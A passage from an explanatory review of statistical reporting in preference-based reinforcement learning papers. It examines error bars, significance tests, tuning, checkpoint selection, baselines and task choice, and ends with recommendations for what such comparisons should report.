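| Ibarz and colleagues (2018) | 9 Atari | 1,133 to 6,800 | 3 |
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | 4 | 500 to 20,000 | 10 |
| McKinney and colleagues (2023) | Half-Cheetah | 2,000 | 10 rewards with 5 new agents each |
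| Muslimani and Taylor (2025) | 9 | Varied by task | 5 |
| *PAWS* (2026) | 10 Meta-World; 4 locomotion | 50 and 500 | 10 |
| Nabail and colleagues (2026) | 10 Meta-World | 500 to 10,000 | 10 or 15 |
| Katkuri and colleagues (2026) | 3 Meta-World | 728 VLM-labelled pairs or rankings | 5 |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) | 10 Meta-World; 6 mazes | 10 | 5 |
| Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) | 4 groups of tasks | 2,000 | 5 |
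| *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) | 1 new task | 2,000 for each of 3 source tasks | 3 |
| Torne and colleagues (2026) | 4 on a real robot | 239 to 325 pairs | 20 attempts, not training runs |

### Error bars and tests

Seven of these papers show how much the reporting of uncertainty varies:

| Study | Error bar | Significance test |
|---|---|---|
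| Christiano and colleagues | None shown | None |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Standard deviation | None |
| Lee and colleagues | 95% interval for the interquartile mean | None |
| *PAWS* | Two standard errors | Welch's test, for human labels only |
| Nabail and colleagues | One standard error, at the final step | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Katkuri and colleagues | One standard error | Paired t-test with Holm correction |
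| Yang, Hu and colleagues | Not defined in the main text | None in the main text |

A reader who mistakes one kind of error bar for another can reach the wrong conclusion. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the bar extends 15 points on each side when it shows the standard deviation, 4.7 for one standard error, 9.5 for two, and 10.7 for a 95% t-interval.

On the Meta-World task Push Back, for example, Yang, Hu and colleagues report 17.7 ± 2.0 for OPRIDE and 14.0 ± 1.1 for IDRL, the best competing method on that task, with five runs each. Welch's test gives *p* = 0.15 if the ± is a standard error and *p* = 0.01 if it is a standard deviation.

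*UBP2* reports the interquartile mean of success over all runs and the whole of training, but gives a standard error for the final evaluation only. On Handle Press, it reports a score of 93.4 with a standard error of 0.0. The runs presumably all finished with the same success rate, but they may have learned at different speeds, so the score of 93.4 still has some uncertainty.

Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with three baselines on ten tasks and marked 21 of the 30 differences as significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two, so most are probably real. They describe no correction for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, which no difference on the seven tasks with ten seeds could meet. A two-sided signed-rank test on ten pairs can't give a *p*-value below 2/2<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.0020, even if UBP2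 wins every pair.

*PAWS* tests its results more carefully. For the human-label experiment, the researchers trained each of the ten runs on a different person's answers, so the error bars include variation between people. They then made 24 comparisons with baselines. On Door Open, the simple-network version of PAWS remained significantly better than five of the six baselines after a Bonferroni correction. On Button Press, only the advantage over behaviour cloning remained significant, even under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The paper reports no such tests for its much larger experiments with simulated labels, but it gives enough information to run them.

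### DPPO with 50 and 500 comparisons

DPPO, which learns a policy without an explicit reward, is one of the baselines in *PAWS*. An appendix gives its success rates on ten Meta-World tasks. On Faucet Close, the rate rose from 22 ± 5% with 50 comparisons to 32 ± 5% with 500. On Plate Slide, it fell from 17 ± 5% to 10 ± 2%. The following steps test whether these changes could be due to chance:

1. The ± is two standard errors, so halve it. For Faucet Close, both standard errors are 2.5.
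2. Combine them to get the standard error of the change: √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.54. For Plate Slide, it is √(2.5² + 1²) = 2.69.
3. Divide the change by its standard error. This gives *z* = 10/3.54 = 2.8 for Faucet Close and −7/2.69 = −2.6 for Plate Slide.
4. Look up the number of runs. The paper used ten seeds, few enough to make Welch's test more suitable than the normal distribution.
5. Correct for the ten tasks. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05/10 = 0.005.

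| Task | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons | *z* | *p*, normal | *p*, Welch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 15 ± 4 | 15 ± 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Door Open | 15 ± 5 | 15 ± 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drawer Open | 9 ± 3 | 13 ± 2 | 2.2 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| Faucet Close | 22 ± 5 | 32 ± 5 | 2.8 | 0.0047 | 0.011 |
| Lever Pull | 6 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 | −2.8 | 0.0047 | 0.011 |
| Peg Insert Side | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 | – | – | – |
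| Plate Slide | 17 ± 5 | 10 ± 2 | −2.6 | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| Push Back | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | −1.4 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Sweep Into | 9 ± 2 | 9 ± 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Window Close | 29 ± 7 | 35 ± 3 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Four changes look significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. With the normal distribution, Faucet Close and Lever Pull barely pass the Bonferroni limit. With Welch's test, no change passes either the Bonferroni limit or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

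Rounding adds more uncertainty. The true change on Lever Pull could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, and each ± anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, so the magnitude of its *z*-value could be anywhere from 0.9 to 8.5. The raw scores of the ten runs would remove this uncertainty and allow a paired test if the two budgets shared seeds.

The average success rate over the ten tasks rose from 12.7% to 13.7%. The standard error of this change is about 0.8 points, so there is no good evidence that DPPO benefited from ten times as many comparisons. DPPO was designed to also use a large set of unlabelled recordings, which the experiment did not provide, so this result doesn't show that it is a poor method. *PAWS* acknowledges this and leaves DPPO out of its main tables.

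### PAWS and Preference Transformer

Preference Transformer has the highest average success rate of the baselines in the main Meta-World table of *PAWS*. Applying the same method to the ten-task averages gives:

| Comparisons | PAWS version | PAWS | Preference Transformer | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple network | 50.8% | 50.1% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | Transformer | 51.6% | 50.1% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
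| 500 | Simple network | 78.3% | 73.5% | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 500 | Transformer | 78.2% | 73.5% | 4.7 | 0.6 |

With 500 comparisons, the gap is about eight times its standard error, so random variation between seeds can't explain it. With 50, the two methods are too close to tell apart. At least one version of PAWS beats all the baselines on five of the ten tasks with 50 comparisons, one of them by a single point, and ties for first place on a sixth, although the paper claims that PAWS beats them all on most tasks with either number of comparisons.

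The gain with 500 comparisons is also less certain on individual tasks. The simple-network version of PAWS scored higher than Preference Transformer on nine tasks and the same on Plate Slide. The gaps on Door Open, Lever Pull, Sweep Into and Window Close are significant under Welch's test after a Bonferroni correction. Only the gap on Door Open, where the rates were 98% and 87%, would be significant whatever the published figures were before rounding.

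The stronger claim in the locomotion table's caption is that both versions beat every baseline on all four tasks at both budgets. This is false in three of the table's 16 cases. On Half-Cheetah with 50 comparisons, for instance, the simple network's return was 810, compared with 1,029 for P-IQL. On Hopper with 50 comparisons, the simple network came first, with 512 ± 57 against 500 ± 28 for Preference Transformer, but the difference has a standard error of 32 and a 95% interval of about −57 to 81, which includes zero.

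Other close results can't be tested from the published table. Nabail and colleagues conclude that every component of UBP2 matters, but removing the bonus for uncertain rewards lowered the average score only from 76.1 to 75.5, and raised the score on Door Open from 70.7 to 84.5. The paper gives no standard errors for these averages over training, and the version without the bonus was run with only five seeds per task.

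### Tuning

More random seeds make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct an unfair comparison. A comparison is unfair, for example, if researchers use the true reward to tune a method that is supposed to work without it.

Nabail and colleagues chose how many steps ahead UBP2 plans, either 7 or 11, separately for each task. The table shows their scores for five tasks on which they kept 7:

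| Task | 7 steps | 11 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| Window Close | 93.1 | 91.6 |
| Handle Press | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| Sweep Into | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| Drawer Open | 77.7 | 71.5 |

On Sweep Into, the number of steps changes UBP2's ranking. With 7 steps, UBP2 narrowly beats RUNE (35.5). With 11, it falls well behind both RUNE and MRN (28.3). The experimenters could see which setting was better only because the simulator measures true success. Someone teaching a robot a task without such a measure would have to choose the setting another way, such as by having a person judge a few test runs.

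A new method may also get more suitable settings than its baselines. An important setting in PAWS is the effective sample size, which measures how many segments the policy really learns from:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_N)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_N^2}$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_N$ are the weights of the $N$ segments. With 500 segments, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 500 if all have equal weights, and 50 if 50 have equal weights and the rest have zero weight. The main Meta-World experiments set $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 10% of the data. In a separate experiment with six values from 5% to 50%, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, on three tasks that also appear in the main results.

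The baselines used the settings recommended by CPL's developers, who had produced imperfect behaviour by adding random noise to an expert's actions. The PAWS recordings instead came from four policies of different skill. *PAWS* acknowledges that noisy expert data would probably favour methods that weight each action separately. The baselines might therefore have done better with settings chosen for the new data, although the paper doesn't measure by how much. Further tuning might also have helped PAWS, since a share larger than the 10% setting worked better with 50 comparisons.

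### The best checkpoint

A policy's score goes up and down during training, so reporting its highest single score favours lucky results. *PAWS* tested each policy in 25 attempts at regular intervals, averaged every eight neighbouring results and reported the highest average.

Each of these averages uses 200 attempts. If a policy's true success rate stays at 50%, each average has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of ten separate averages would typically be about 5 points too high. Adding seeds doesn't correct this, because the peak of every new run is too high for the same reason.

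This bias partly cancels when every method is scored at its peak, but a method with more checkpoints or more erratic scores still gains more. *PAWS* lists a test every 250 training steps for its own method and every 5,000 for the baselines. The number of tests also depends on how long each method trained, which the hyperparameter tables do not give. Choosing the peak requires the true success rate, so it is another way of tuning on the true reward.

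Katkuri and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the policy reached after a fixed 100,000 steps. The choice of which policy to report can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two Atari algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues compared.

### Copied and adapted baselines

Copying a baseline's score from another paper saves computation, but the score may depend on details that the new experiment doesn't share. *PAWS* provides an example within a single paper. Behaviour cloning ignores the preference labels, yet it scored very differently in the experiments with simulated and human labels, each with 50 comparisons and ten seeds:

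| Task | Behaviour cloning, simulated-label experiment | Behaviour cloning, human-label experiment | Best PAWS version, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 69 ± 3% | 44.7 ± 2.4% | 57.2 ± 5.6% |
| Door Open | 48 ± 6% | 73.6 ± 2.4% | 86.0 ± 3.0% |

The differences are 13 and 8 times their standard errors, so they are not due to chance variation between seeds. The two experiments probably used different recorded segments. Within the second experiment, PAWS scored about 12 points higher than behaviour cloning on both Button Press and Door Open. Compared with the first experiment's behaviour-cloning scores, it would have seemed 12 points worse on Button Press and 38 points better on Door Open.

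Rerunning a baseline can also disadvantage it if the new test lacks something the method needs, as with DPPO. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adapted a method that normally asks people to compare hand-designed features. The new tasks had no such features, so the researchers replaced them with a numerical representation of the written reason for a preference. A poor result for this baseline could come from the original method or the replacement.

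### The choice of tasks

Suppose a new method is no better than an old one on average, but its true advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers try 20 tasks and publish only the five where the new method does best, it will typically appear about 12 points better. Even unlimited seeds would not reveal the problem, because the advantage on those five tasks is real.

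Katkuri and colleagues used only three tasks because it took multiple trials to find ones on which their VLM worked. Their results therefore compare the labelling methods on tasks where the VLM can judge progress, and do not show how well VLM labels work on Meta-World in general.

Yang, Hu and colleagues use different tasks in different tables. Their main comparison has ten Meta-World tasks, their test of OPRIDE's components has seven, and their test against wrong rewards has a different set of seven. Only Sweep appears in all three. They don't explain the changes, which may have an innocent cause, but the results can depend heavily on which tasks are included. In the component test, replacing OPRIDE's choice of pairs with random choice lowered the average score from 83.5 to 58.1. Two tasks, Peg Insert Side and Sweep, account for 65% of that drop. Without them, the average loss would be 13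 points instead of 25.

In an appendix, Nabail and colleagues also report results for UBP2 on two tasks with images as input. UBP2 did better than RUNE and MRN on Walker but worse on Cheetah. The headline average covers only the ten Meta-World tasks, where the agent received joint and object readings, so it doesn't support a claim about robots with cameras.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to choose a task that exposes a particular weakness. The colour swap in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* is a good test of whether written reasons stop a reward network from confusing colour with size, but the gain is little evidence of what would happen on tasks without such a confusion.

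### What to report

A comparison of preference-learning methods should report:

- the number of independent runs for each method, and how many policies share the same learned reward or set of labels
- the score of every run, with a clear definition of any error bar
- the main comparison, the statistical test and the correction for multiple tests, all chosen before the results are known
- the settings tried for each method, including baselines, and the score used to choose between them
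- the training length and the checkpoint used for scoring, fixed in advance and the same for all methods
- the source of each baseline score, and any change to the baseline's code, data or usual conditions
- every task tried, including those on which the method failed, and the reason for leaving any out
- the number of comparisons actually used, who or what labelled them, and the estimated error rate
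- the scores of the same training algorithm with the true reward and with a constant reward.
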